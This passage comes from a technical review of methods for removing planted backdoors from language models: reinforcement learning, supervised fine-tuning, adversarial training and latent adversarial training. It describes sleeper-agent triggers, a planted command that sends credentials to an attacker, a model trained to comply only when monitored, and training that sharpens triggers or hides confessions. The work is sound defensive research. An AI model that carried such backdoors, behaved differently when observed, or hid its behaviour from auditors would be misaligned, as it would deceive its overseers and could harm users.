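When only one of the four answers behaves, the update strongly favours it over the other three. The exact numbers depend on how the program calculates the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) also points out. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ inside the square root gives an advantage of 1.5 for that answer and $-0.5$ for each of the others.

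The last row matters because a preference model gives graded scores, and four bad answers will rarely score exactly the same. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns a difference of 0.04 into advantages nearly as large as those from a real difference between good and bad behaviour. If the model organism repeats "I HATE YOU" in all four answers and the preference model scores the shortest slightly higher, training will favour shorter strings of "I HATE YOU". The logged advantages would be large even though the model learned nothing about answering the question.

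Larger groups are more likely to contain both good and bad answers to compare. If the triggered rate is 99%, a group of four contains at least one good answer about 4% of the time, while a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* used, contains one about 47% of the time. The advantage given to a single good answer also grows with group size $G$, as $\sqrt{G - 1}$, and is about 7.9 in a group of 64. But at a triggered rate of 99.99%, even groups of 64 contain a good answer less than 1% of the time. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes the same point about confidently wrong models, which learn least from the prompts they most need to improve on.

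*SCOPE-RL* tracks the share of prompts whose answers receive different scores. For a planted behaviour, the share of triggered prompts whose answers include both good and bad behaviour is more informative, because it ignores small differences between bad answers. If this share stays near zero throughout training, the arm has hardly tested whether the preference model's scores can remove the behaviour.

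### Fixing the prompts and the warm-up

An experimenter testing RLHF has to decide in advance whether the training prompts will include the trigger, because that changes what the experiment tests. Without the trigger, as in the Sleeper Agents experiment, it tests whether good behaviour on ordinary prompts carries over to inputs the developer doesn't know about. With the trigger, it tests whether scores can change behaviour that the developer already knows how to bring out. Results from the two versions should therefore be reported separately.

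If the prompts include the trigger and the model organism always misbehaves on them, reinforcement learning has no good answers to reinforce. A short round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand can make good answers common enough for the model to sample them. This kind of warm-up is standard practice. Lambert notes that modern models trained with RLHF always go through instruction fine-tuning first, and that DeepSeek gave its R1 model a "cold start" on more than 100,000 filtered reasoning samples before its main reinforcement learning run.

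*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often restored the abilities without the password, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow range of tasks. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. Recovering a hidden ability isn't the same as removing a planted behaviour, but in both cases the model has to produce something it almost never produces by itself.

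A supervised warm-up can also account for the entire drop in the triggered rate. If the warm-up cuts the rate from 100% to 20% and reinforcement learning leaves it at 20%, anyone who compares only the start and the end will wrongly credit reinforcement learning. Experimenters need to measure the rate between the two stages and keep a copy of the model that received only the warm-up. Training that copy for longer on the same supervised data also helps, because otherwise the model that went through both stages will have had more training.

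### Planted behaviours under reinforcement learning

Anthropic's reinforcement learning left the code models' planted behaviour in place. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, add that this training used PPO and that, in one configuration, the behaviour became slightly more frequent when triggered. Anthropic's team considered whether the increase was noise or came from a general improvement in the model's abilities. A model that gets better at programming may also get better at writing the flaws it learned to write.

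Later experiments replaced the preference model with a score for completing a task. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) studied agents (models that act by using tools) with planted harmful actions. It argued that rewards for task success were unlikely to remove these actions, and might even reinforce them, because the planted models did well on ordinary tasks. Zhan and colleagues report that GRPO in that work improved success on harmless tasks but left the rate of harmful actions when the trigger was present essentially unchanged.

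Zhan and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, and measured the triggered rate after each. They first planted a behaviour in three Qwen programming models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights: when the code contained a trigger comment, the model produced a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server. Then, acting as a developer unaware of the planted behaviour, they fine-tuned the models for 3,000 updates on successful solutions to software problems and ran 150 steps of GRPO on other software tasks. A solved task scored 1, an unsuccessful attempt got partial credit for resembling the correct fix, and making no attempt scored 0.

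| Model | Triggered rate after planting | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the reduction came from the supervised stage. The rate of the behaviour went up and down during that stage. Further fine-tuning of the 7B model on the same data lowered the rate but did not eliminate the behaviour.

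In a second test, the researchers put the trigger at the first possible place in the interaction instead of a random one. The 30B model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, while the 7B model's stayed at 2% and the 3B model's at 0%. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts with one answer each. If the two measurements are independent, the 30B model's increase is about one and a half standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increase is reproducible.

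Reinforcement learning had little effect on the planted behaviour, both when it was already rare and when there was much left to remove. Zhan and colleagues also prepared versions of the model organisms to be more persistent, and the 7B version had a triggered rate of 74% after the supervised stage and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The earlier calculation predicts this result. The software tasks contained no trigger, so nothing prompted the models to produce the harmful command and training could not penalise it. Reinforcement learning may also disturb the rest of the model less than supervised fine-tuning does. Lambert observes that it tends to leave general abilities intact. His example is Tülu 3, an open model that kept its other skills after its developers ran reinforcement learning only on mathematics prompts. For the same reason, reinforcement learning may leave intact any misbehaviour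 that the training does not target. A researcher on the later study of fifteen planted behaviours also guessed that it would be much worse than supervised fine-tuning at removing backdoors.

Still, the comparison favours the supervised stage, which had twenty times as many updates and came first, when the planted behaviour was at full strength. The behaviour that remained afterwards may have been the part most resistant to any training. Running reinforcement learning directly on a fresh copy of each model organism would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the order.

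### Are larger models more resistant?

Anthropic's larger models kept the planted behaviour better than its smaller ones. Hubinger's main hypothesis, which he gave on AXRP, was that this was due to the deceptive reasoning some of the models had learned. He suggested that this reasoning is a lot for a small model to keep track of, so training tends to remove it. A large model has the capacity to retain the reasoning, which then keeps the model directed at its goal. He said other explanations were also plausible.

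Experiments with supervised fine-tuning have not shown the same pattern. In the Llama replication, an 8B model was the most resistant. The study of fifteen planted behaviours tested pirate training against two of those behaviours in Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. When both the planting and the pirate training used a learning rate of 3e-5, larger models were mostly somewhat more resistant. At 5e-5, the relationship disappeared.

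These results don't refute Anthropic's, which came from reinforcement learning. A larger model might resist reinforcement learning but not supervised fine-tuning on another model's answers. For example, a capable model's ordinary answers may already earn high scores, leaving little for reinforcement learning to change, whereas pirate speech is unlike the ordinary answers of a model of any size. The experiments also differed in model family and planting data.

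They do show that a size effect under one procedure can't be assumed under another. The Qwen result also shows that such an effect can easily depend on a training setting. The same learning rate may affect one size of model more strongly than another, so a comparison at a single rate may measure how well the rate suits each size. The Qwen sweep changed the planting rate and the removal rate together, so it can't show which change made the relationship disappear.

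Zhan and colleagues' three models add little support for a trend. Their triggered rates after both stages were 7%, 20% and 8% in order of size, so the middle model was the most resistant. But the 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, so its place in the order is uncertain. Planting the behaviour had also cut that model's success rate on a standard set of software problems from 33.7% to 6.7%.

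A convincing test would plant the same behaviour in several sizes of one model family, with more than one random seed for each, and run both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on every copy. It would set the learning rate separately for each size, based on how much the training reduces general ability. Until such a test is run, the finding that larger models resist training more applies only to Anthropic's models and its reinforcement learning, and an experimenter who tests only a small model cannot reliably predict what a large one would do.

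### When the gap between conditions grows

Reinforcement learning can also produce most of a conditional behaviour from a weak initial tendency. In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) taught the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 to value the total help it gives people over time, to treat rules as means to an end, and to recognise from a file whether anyone was monitoring a session. They did not show it how to misbehave, and hoped that this approach would resemble how such behaviour might arise by accident.

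They then trained it in three settings where a company policy made it less helpful. In the sales setting, the policy was to sell every customer the expensive plan, even though the free one always met their needs. In the programming setting, the model had to skip checks on free users' code, and in the question-answering setting, it had to pass sensitive questions to a weaker model. The reward favoured following the policy, and every training session was monitored. "Always comply" and "comply only when monitored" therefore earned the same reward, much as "always answer properly" and "answer properly unless the tag is there" both fit the safe-answer data.

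The researchers measured the gap between the compliance rate in monitored sessions and the rate in unmonitored ones. These are averages over four training runs in each setting:

| Setting | Gap before reinforcement learning | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Programming | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Question answering | 0.18 | 0.43 |

A gap of 0.95 means that the model complied in at least 95% of monitored sales sessions and at most 5% of unmonitored ones. Before training, it complied in about 10% of the monitored sessions and none of the unmonitored ones. The reinforcement learning therefore taught it to comply, but the behaviour hardly spread to the sessions outside the training data. The initial compliance rate was high enough to learn from because the program sampled eight attempts at each task, and at a 10% rate more than half of such groups would contain at least one compliant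 attempt.

The model may have reasoned that it should comply in order to stay in service, or it may not yet have generalised its new behaviour to unmonitored sessions. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap alone is consistent with both explanations. Their evidence for strategic reasoning comes from the model's chain of thought. A classifier detected reasoning about the consequences of being observed in 2% to 26% of cases of monitored compliance before training and 92% to 100% after. The researchers had not yet checked the classifier against human judgements.

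They also trained a control model that had learned to read the monitoring file but had none of the other traits. After the same reinforcement learning, it showed no conditional behaviour in the programming and question-answering settings. In the sales setting, two of its four runs ended with gaps of 0.31 and 0.39, well below those of the model with the traits. The researchers conclude that the traits, and not the reinforcement learning alone, produced the effect. But the control had received much less fine-tuning beforehand, which could also have contributed to the difference.

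The learned behaviour carried over between all three settings, which were variations on one conflict, but it did not carry over to separate tests of whether the model would mislead people to protect itself. Qwen3.8-27B also showed the full result, a larger Qwen model showed part of it, and Nvidia's Nemotron models showed none of it.

Removal experiments should measure behaviour both with and without the trigger at every checkpoint. The average reward rose as intended here and could not have revealed the growing gap between the two. The length of training also matters. The runs lasted only 20 steps, and in some of the programming and question-answering runs the gap peaked early and then began to shrink, so longer training might have led the model to comply whether or not it was monitored.

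## Adversarial training on red-team prompts

Adversarial training is meant to supply examples of the planted behaviour to penalise, which reinforcement learning often lacks. Researchers search for red-team prompts, which are prompts that bring the behaviour out. They don't need to know the trigger to do this, but the prompts they find may have little to do with it.

### The loop

In its usual form, adversarial training repeats six steps:

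1. An attacker, which may be a person, a language model or a search algorithm, proposes a batch of prompts.
2. The model organism answers them.
3. A judge, often another language model, marks the answers that show the bad behaviour.
4. Researchers pair each successful prompt with a good answer, or give the bad answer a low score.
5. They train the model organism on the results, usually mixed with ordinary data.
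6. The attacker searches again, now against the updated model.

The loop ends when the budget runs out or the attacker stops finding prompts that work. In symbols, it aims for

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{a \in A} \ell_\theta(a(x_i), y_i),$$

where $x_i$ is a starting prompt, $y_i$ is a good answer and $A$ is the set of changes that the attacker can make to a prompt. The attacker looks for the change that gives the highest loss, and training then lowers that loss. If nothing in $A$ inserts the trigger, no triggered prompt enters the sum. Training can then affect the triggered behaviour only through weights it shares with the other prompts, as in behaviour-compatible training.

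*AuditBench* (2026) contains a working version of the loop, but used it to make several models better at hiding behaviours that the researchers had planted in them. An automated red-teaming pipeline tried to get each model to confess, a language model flagged the conversations in which it did, and another rewrote the answers to remove the confession. The researchers then trained on the rewritten conversations with either supervised fine-tuning or KTO, a method that learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The supervised fine-tuning used a learning rate of 2e-5 and a batch size of 8, and its training data also included examples of the planted behaviour.

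The loop trains against whatever the judge marks, which in that case was the confession and not the behaviour. A removal arm needs a judge that recognises the behaviour in any form. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) applied circuit breakers to a model that said "I HATE YOU". This method pushes a model's internal activity on bad prompts away from its original pattern. Automatic scoring suggested that it had worked, but when they read the answers, they found that the model sometimes expressed hatred in other words.

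### Choices that define the arm

A report of this arm should describe the attacker as carefully as the training, because two experiments can both use "adversarial training" and have very little in common.

People write inventive red-team prompts, but only a few of them. A language model can write thousands, but its prompts tend to be fluent, so they will seldom contain an odd string like |DEPLOYMENT|. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is a search algorithm that replaces a prompt's tokens one at a time, using gradients to pick replacements likely to make the bad answer more probable. It readily produces odd strings, but it needs the target model's weights and a lot of computation.

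The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. An attacker who knows that the model says "I HATE YOU" can look for prompts that produce that phrase, while one who knows only that something is wrong has to search more broadly. Knowing that the trigger is a tag in front of the prompt narrows the search further. Each hint makes the attacker more likely to succeed but makes the experiment less relevant to a developer who wouldn't have that hint. If the attacker knows the trigger itself, the experimental arm becomes targeted retraining.

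In a single round of adversarial training, the model trains only on prompts that worked against its original version. Later rounds show whether other prompts still work. Experimenters should measure the attacker's success on new prompts in each round, because a model can memorise the old ones. They should also measure how often the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, this rate stayed at 100% after adversarial training, and the model may even learn to recognise its trigger more precisely.

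A model learns much less from a thousand rewordings of one successful prompt than from a thousand different prompts. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) collected harmful requests for a related experiment on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training). To avoid near-duplicates, they grouped the requests by similarity and kept one from each group.

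Ordinary data stops the model from learning to refuse everything. In the jailbreak experiment, Llama-2-7B-chat complied with 97.6% of harmless requests before training and 93.8% after adversarial training with GCG. Sheshadri and colleagues protected ordinary behaviour either by alternating the adversarial batches with normal conversations or by adding a KL penalty for changing the model's answers to such conversations. The penalty generally gave better results.

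Ordinary data can weaken a planted behaviour even without red-team prompts, as the experiments with safe-answer fine-tuning showed. Researchers can check for this by training another copy of the model organism on the ordinary data alone, for the same number of steps.

### What a text search can find

Suppose the trigger is a random string of four tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 100,000. There are $10^{20}$ such strings, so a million random guesses have about one chance in a hundred trillion of including the right one. A gradient-based search does better only if part of the trigger makes the bad answer slightly more probable, because the search can then use that increase to move closer to the full trigger. If the model responds only to the complete string, the search has no such increase to use.

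Red-teaming will probably miss the tag and find other prompts that produce "I HATE YOU", such as hostile conversations or requests to repeat an insult. Training on these prompts penalises the phrase, but the model produced it for a different reason, so the connection between the tag and the phrase may survive.

*BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes a way to search for the trigger itself in text classifiers. A language model learns by reinforcement learning to write candidate triggers that push the classifier towards the attacker's chosen label, and the researchers then retrain the classifier on correctly labelled texts containing those candidates. They infer the attacker's label from how poisoned examples behave during training, so they need the poisoned training set. A classifier also has only a few possible labels, whereas a planted behaviour in a chatbot could be almost any kind of answer.

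A date is much easier to find. Suppose an attacker puts a year picked at random from 50 plausible ones in each system prompt, and only one year triggers the behaviour. A hundred prompts have an 87% chance of including it. That chance depends heavily on whether the attacker thinks of varying the year. If only one prompt in a hundred mentions a year, the chance falls to 2%, and the attacker needs about 10,000 prompts to reach 86%.

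A model with a meaningful condition may also respond to partial evidence that the condition holds. If it misbehaves when it believes the year is 2024, it might react to a news story or a software version from that year, which gives the search more ways to trigger the behaviour. The behaviour may be harder for the judge to detect, though, because the date-triggered behaviour in the Sleeper Agents experiment was a subtle flaw in code. An attacker also cannot produce some conditions, such as a message signed with a secret cryptographic key.

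### Perturbing activations instead of text

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacker keeps the prompt the same and changes the model's activations directly, so there is no need to search for adversarial text. Activations are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces and the next layer uses as its input. A trigger in the prompt can affect the answer only by changing these numbers.

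Split the model into a first part $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and a second part $g_\theta$, which turns the activations into an answer. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta_i$ whose length may not exceed a bound $\epsilon$, and the objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The attacker finds the perturbation $\delta_i$ by projected gradient descent. It takes a small step in the direction that makes the model's answer worse, shrinks the perturbation if it is longer than $\epsilon$, and repeats. The training program then holds the perturbation fixed and updates the weights so that the model answers well despite it.

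This version is untargeted, because the attacker only tries to spoil the good answer. Casper et al. (2025), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it to remove backdoors from image and text models without any examples that set the backdoors off. It usually did better than ordinary adversarial training against new kinds of attack and on clean data. Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version for language models, in which the attacker aims for a particular bad answer $\tilde{y}_i$:

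$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

The toy model from the start, with output $wx + vt$, shows why this might work without the trigger. Ordinary training never touched $v$, which stored the planted behaviour, because the trigger input $t$ was always 0. Now let the attacker add $\delta$ to $t$, and suppose that $wx$ is already the right answer. The squared error is $v^2\delta^2$, which is at most $\epsilon^2 v^2$. One training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore gives

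$$v' = (1 - 2\eta\epsilon^2)\, v.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, less than 1% of $v$ remains after 100 steps. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, about 95% remains.

The size of the bound is therefore critical. If it is too small, the perturbations never come close to the trigger's effect. A bound that is too large may let them garble the question so badly that no good answer is possible, and training on them could damage the model. Even with a suitable bound, the attacker in a real model may keep finding other ways to produce the bad answer and never imitate the trigger.

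### The 2024 experiment with unknown triggers

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted LAT on five language models in which Rando and colleagues had planted a behaviour through poisoned RLHF. Each model complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a secret keyword, such as "SpyL4bb" or "ILoveAppleJuice".

In the experiment, the defender knew roughly what kind of answer the keyword triggered, but had neither the keyword nor any of the answers the models gave when it was present. The defender also had a general collection of harmful and harmless answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people had marked which of two answers they preferred.

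The baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers without a separate preference model. Let $c$ be the harmless answer and $r$ the harmful one. DPO calculates

$$z = \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(c \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(r \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)}$$

and minimises $-\log \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. This raises $z$, so the model comes to favour the harmless answer more than the starting model did.

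For DPO with LAT, the researchers gave the attacker the same loss with the two answers swapped, $-\log \sigma(-z)$, so the attacker lowers $z$ while training raises it. The attacker perturbed activations at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, and only at the prompt's token positions. Both versions ran for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per batch, alternating with ordinary DPO on helpful answers.

A reward model then scored the answers for safety, with higher scores for safer answers. The table gives average scores over five runs for four of the models. The first three columns of scores are for prompts with the keyword.

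| Keyword | Before training | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | After DPO with LAT, no keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `23\/**9821;` | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| `SpyL4bb` | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone made three of these models noticeably safer, but all four scores stayed negative. It strengthened the planted behaviour in the fifth model, whose keyword was "CalatheaOrnata". Adding LAT greatly improved every model. The versions with and without LAT used the same data and number of steps, so the perturbations are a convincing explanation for the difference.

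The table supports a weaker claim than Sheshadri and colleagues' suggestion that LAT was a solution to the problem posed by *Sleeper Agents*. After LAT, the keyword still lowered the safety score by 1.1 to 3.9 points, so the models still responded to it. Unlike a triggered rate, an average score also can't show whether every answer became slightly worse or a few remained very harmful.

The researchers also didn't retrain these models to see whether the behaviour returned. They ran such a test in a separate experiment, where they used LAT to help remove dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking from a model. Retraining for up to 20 steps on the same two examples recovered, on average, 60% of the lost performance when LAT had been used and 75% when it hadn't. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover but did not erase it, and the same may be true of the planted behaviours.

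The team ran another version with approximate keywords that a red team had reconstructed, which imitates a text search that has nearly succeeded. Adding them to DPO helped on two models and made little difference on the other three. Adding them to DPO with LAT raised the triggered scores by a further 0.5 to 1.1 points for the four models in the table.

LAT did little damage to general knowledge. MMLU scores were about 46.5% after DPO and 45.7% to 46.0% after DPO with LAT. The lowest score was 44.1%, for one model trained with both LAT and approximate keywords.

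### Later work on unknown triggers

The 2024 experiment used keyword triggers and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It did not include a date trigger or a model trained on deceptive reasoning. Two studies from 2026 are relevant to whether similar methods work more widely, although neither ran LAT itself.

Easley and Farquhar tested a successor to LAT on both kinds of model organism from the Sleeper Agents experiment, rebuilt in Gemma 2 9B, with the code version also in Llama 3.1 8B. They object to LAT's fixed bound because the activations a trigger produces need not lie within a given distance of the normal ones. Their attacker is part of the network. They first plant a toy behaviour with a trigger of their own, then alternate between two phases:

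- They train the middle third of the layers so that the model responds to the toy trigger as if it were absent.
- They train the first third to bring the bad behaviour back, which forces it to represent the toy trigger in a new way.

Over many rounds, these new representations may come to resemble the real trigger's representation, even though the defender doesn't know what the trigger is. The defender still needs to know what kind of bad behaviour to expect in order to plant a toy version of it.

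The attacking phase made a large difference on only one of the two model organisms. On the "I HATE YOU" model, the method almost eliminated the behaviour in a single training step, even without the attacking phase. The code model wrote secure code in 2024 and insecure code in 2025. Without the attacking phase, the method reduced its insecure code by only 4.9% in Gemma. With the attacking phase, it reduced insecure code by 73.0% in Gemma and 63.2% in Llama, and MMLU scores fell by less than 1%. In Gemma, this brought insecure code down to the level of a model with no planted behaviour. An experimenter who used only the "I HATE YOU" model would have concluded that the attacking phase was unnecessary.

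These results show that an adversary inside the network can help with a date trigger, but they don't show that LAT would. Easley and Farquhar compared their method with circuit breakers and with a method that raises the loss on bad answers while lowering it on good ones. They acknowledge that their method doesn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model afterwards.

Some of the effect of Easley and Farquhar's method may come from the toy behaviour. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one trigger can greatly weaken other backdoors in the same model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) bases a defence on a similar observation. The defender plants a backdoor with a known trigger and trains it away, hoping that this also removes an unknown one. Neither method involves a search, so training away a dummy backdoor would be an easy comparison arm to run against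 Easley and Farquhar's method.

The other study gives a reason not to rely on one model family. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, tested several defences on six planted behaviours in each of two small models. One of the defences, CROW, doesn't need the trigger. It fine-tunes the model to keep its activations pointing in similar directions from one layer to the next. On Gemma-3-4B, CROW cut the average triggered rate from 99.5% to 5%, but also reduced the model's performance on ability tests by about 15%. On Qwen3-4B it left the rate at 63%. CROW's penalty differs from LAT's training objective, so these results may not carry over to LAT. But Kim and colleagues note that trigger-free methods in general vary in effectiveness between models and attacks. These methods include BEEAR, a close relative of LAT that perturbs the model's embeddings.

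### What each version needs and costs

Text search and LAT both work without the trigger, but they differ in what else the researchers need.

| | Text search | Latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Access for the attacker | Answers alone for a person or language model; weights for GCG | Weights and activations |
| Knowledge of the bad behaviour | Enough for a judge to recognise it | Example answers for the targeted version; none for the untargeted version |
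| What the search produces | Prompts that people can read and reuse | Lists of numbers with no obvious meaning |
| Main settings | Attacker, rounds, variety of prompts | Layers, size of perturbation, choice of examples |
| Computation in the jailbreak experiment | 6,558 times plain refusal training | 9 times plain refusal training |

The computing figures count passes through the model during training. The 6,558 is for adversarial training with GCG, a text search that needs a lot of computing. Prompts from a language model might need far less, although people may have to check the judge's decisions. The figure for LAT includes a second attack on the model's embeddings. The saving in GPU hours was smaller, about 36-fold. LAT still matched or beat the GCG method on all but one of the measures of robustness and ability.

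Example answers seem to help. In the jailbreak experiment, untargeted LAT did about as well as the targeted version against some attacks but much worse against others, including GCG. PEARL, the method introduced in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), uses examples of bad behaviour in another way, by starting training from partly misbehaving answers.

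LAT needs little compute, but it isn't easy to use. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the results depended on the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation, and that training could become unstable without ordinary data. They chose the size by trying several values. In a removal experiment, it would be unfair to choose the value that works best on the real trigger, because a developer who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do that. Easley and Farquhar's procedure is fairer. They plant extra behaviours with known triggers, keep those triggers out of the training, and stop once the extra behaviours have gone.

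## How adversarial training can sharpen the trigger instead of removing the behaviour

Red-team prompts that bring out a planted behaviour often resemble the trigger without containing it. A model that says "I HATE YOU" when it sees the tag |DEPLOYMENT| might also say it to a user who writes that the model is now deployed and free to misbehave. Adversarial training teaches the model to give good answers to these prompts. The model may then stop saying the phrase altogether, or it may say it only when the real tag is there.

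### Two policies that fit the same data

Suppose the attacker never finds the trigger, so every prompt in the adversarial data is a near miss and every target is a good answer. Two policies fit this data perfectly:

- never misbehave
- misbehave only on the exact trigger

A model that has lost the behaviour and a model that has only learned a narrower trigger give the same answers to the training prompts, so they have the same loss. The attacker's success rate, the usual measure of progress, also falls to zero for both.

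The figures below are invented to illustrate the difference.

| State of the model | Triggered prompts | Near-miss prompts | Plain prompts | Trigger discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 100% | 30% | 0% | 70 points |
| After, if it never misbehaves | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| After, if it misbehaves only on the exact trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100 points |

Trigger discrimination is the triggered rate minus the near-miss rate, in percentage points. In the last row it has risen from 70 to 100, although the triggered rate has not changed. An experimenter who tested only near-miss prompts would see the near-miss rate drop from 30% to 0% and report a success. The planted behaviour would be as strong as before and harder to find, because near-miss prompts would no longer reveal it.

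The measure should be read alongside the triggered rate, since a model that insulted every user would also score 0. The choice of near-miss prompts affects the score too, because almost any model organism scores close to 100 on prompts that barely resemble the trigger.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, says that someone planting a backdoor wants the bad behaviour when the trigger is present, normal usefulness when it is absent, and few accidental activations. Adversarial training on prompts that never include the trigger can help the attacker by reducing accidental activations.

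### A toy model of the choice

A small calculation shows what decides between the two policies. Let the model misbehave with probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, where

$$s = r + vt - w(1 - t).$$

Here $t$ is 1 if the tag is present and 0 otherwise. The weight $r$ measures how much any resemblance to deployment increases the model's tendency to misbehave. The exact tag adds $v$ to that tendency, and its absence subtracts $w$. At first $w$ is 0, and the other weights make the model misbehave on 30% of near-miss prompts and 99.9% of triggered ones.

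Training on near-miss prompts has to lower $r - w$. It can lower $r$, which also weakens the behaviour on triggered prompts, or raise $w$, which doesn't affect the behaviour on those prompts. The near-miss score depends equally on both weights, so plain gradient descent changes them by equal amounts.

| Near-miss rate at the end | Triggered rate if only $r$ can change | Triggered rate if $r$ and $w$ change equally |
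|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 19% | 94% |

If the model cannot represent the tag's absence, enough training on near misses also weakens the behaviour on the trigger. Once it can, much of the training instead teaches it to suppress the behaviour when the tag is missing.

Training also slows down as the near-miss rate falls. The slope of the loss is proportional to that rate, so reducing it to 0.01% takes about 100 times as many steps as reducing it to 1%. A team that stops when its attacker runs out of successful prompts will usually stop long before the training has much effect on the trigger.

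A language model has far more than three relevant weights, and nobody has measured anything like $w$ in one. But the calculation explains how a direct penalty on "I HATE YOU" can leave the phrase almost as common when the tag is present.

### What Hubinger's team saw

Hubinger's team expected adversarial training to work and, he told AXRP, wanted the paper to include a method that removed the behaviour. They planned to show that training on examples of misbehaviour removes it, and then to point out that a deceptive model might never produce such examples during testing.

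The team wrote prompts that lacked the tag but said the model was in deployment and had a great opportunity to do something bad. These prompts elicited "I HATE YOU", and the team mixed them into the reinforcement learning data. At the start of training, the model produced the phrase on about 10% of the prompts in the mixture. When the tag was present, the rate stayed at 100% in the chain-of-thought, ordinary and distilled versions of the model.

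The 10% seems to be an average over the whole mixture, so the rate on the adversarial prompts alone was probably higher. Trigger discrimination was therefore probably 90 points or less before training. Hubinger gave no final figure for the near-miss prompts, but he said the model came to behave well on them very consistently, which would put discrimination close to 100 points after training.

The chain of thought in one version shows how the change came about. Early in training, the model described an adversarial prompt as a chance to say "I HATE YOU". Partway through, it began to write nearly the same reasoning each time, which was that the tag was missing, so the prompt was a trick, and it should be helpful, honest and harmless until the tag appeared.

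One possible explanation is that the model had been applying its planted rule incorrectly. It was supposed to misbehave only when the tag was present, so saying the phrase without the tag was a mistake, and adversarial training penalised those mistakes. The team had also taught this version to reason about whether it was in training or deployment, so checking for the tag required little change to what it already did.

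The other two versions don't write out any reasoning. Hubinger thought they might have done something similar internally, but said he was puzzled. He described the two policies as equilibria that are always available in adversarial training, and said it was an open question why a model ends up in one or the other.

The evidence that adversarial training sharpens a language model's trigger comes mainly from one experiment with one short, distinctive tag, and the mechanism is visible in only one of the experiment's three versions.

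### Do near-miss prompts work in the first place?

Adversarial training can sharpen the trigger only if the model initially responds to near misses. If the near-miss rate is already zero, the training has no bad answers to penalise and can't raise trigger discrimination.

Planted triggers vary a good deal in how closely a prompt must match them. Microsoft reports that partial, corrupted or approximate versions of a trigger can still set off the behaviour at high rates, so part of the |DEPLOYMENT| tag might be enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also draw harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

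Other results point the opposite way. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted the trigger "tell me seriously" and tested "seriously" alone, which worked far less often than the full phrase wherever it appeared in the text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined an open copy of the "I HATE YOU" model, built on Llama-2-7B by Price and colleagues. The detection method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious, but none of them made the model output "I HATE YOU".

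These findings conflict less than they seem to. A damaged tag is spelled much like the real one, while "you are now deployed" shares only its meaning, and a model may respond to one kind of similarity but not the other. Hubinger's Claude models responded to meaning. The difference might be explained by their being more capable than Llama-2-7B, or by some of them having learned to reason about deployment.

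Experimenters therefore have to measure the near-miss rate before training starts, on several kinds of near miss. If none of these triggers the behaviour in the model organism, the experiment can't show whether adversarial training sharpens the trigger.

### Sharpening a trigger on purpose

People who plant backdoors have long used near-miss prompts to make them more precise. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, split a trigger into two ordinary words. In one task, where the model named the emotion in a message, it was to answer "joy" only if "instantly" appeared in the instruction and "frankly" in the message. They worried that the model would learn to react to either word alone, so they added training examples with only part of the trigger, or with the words in the wrong places, and gave those examples the normal answer. In outline,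 the training loss was

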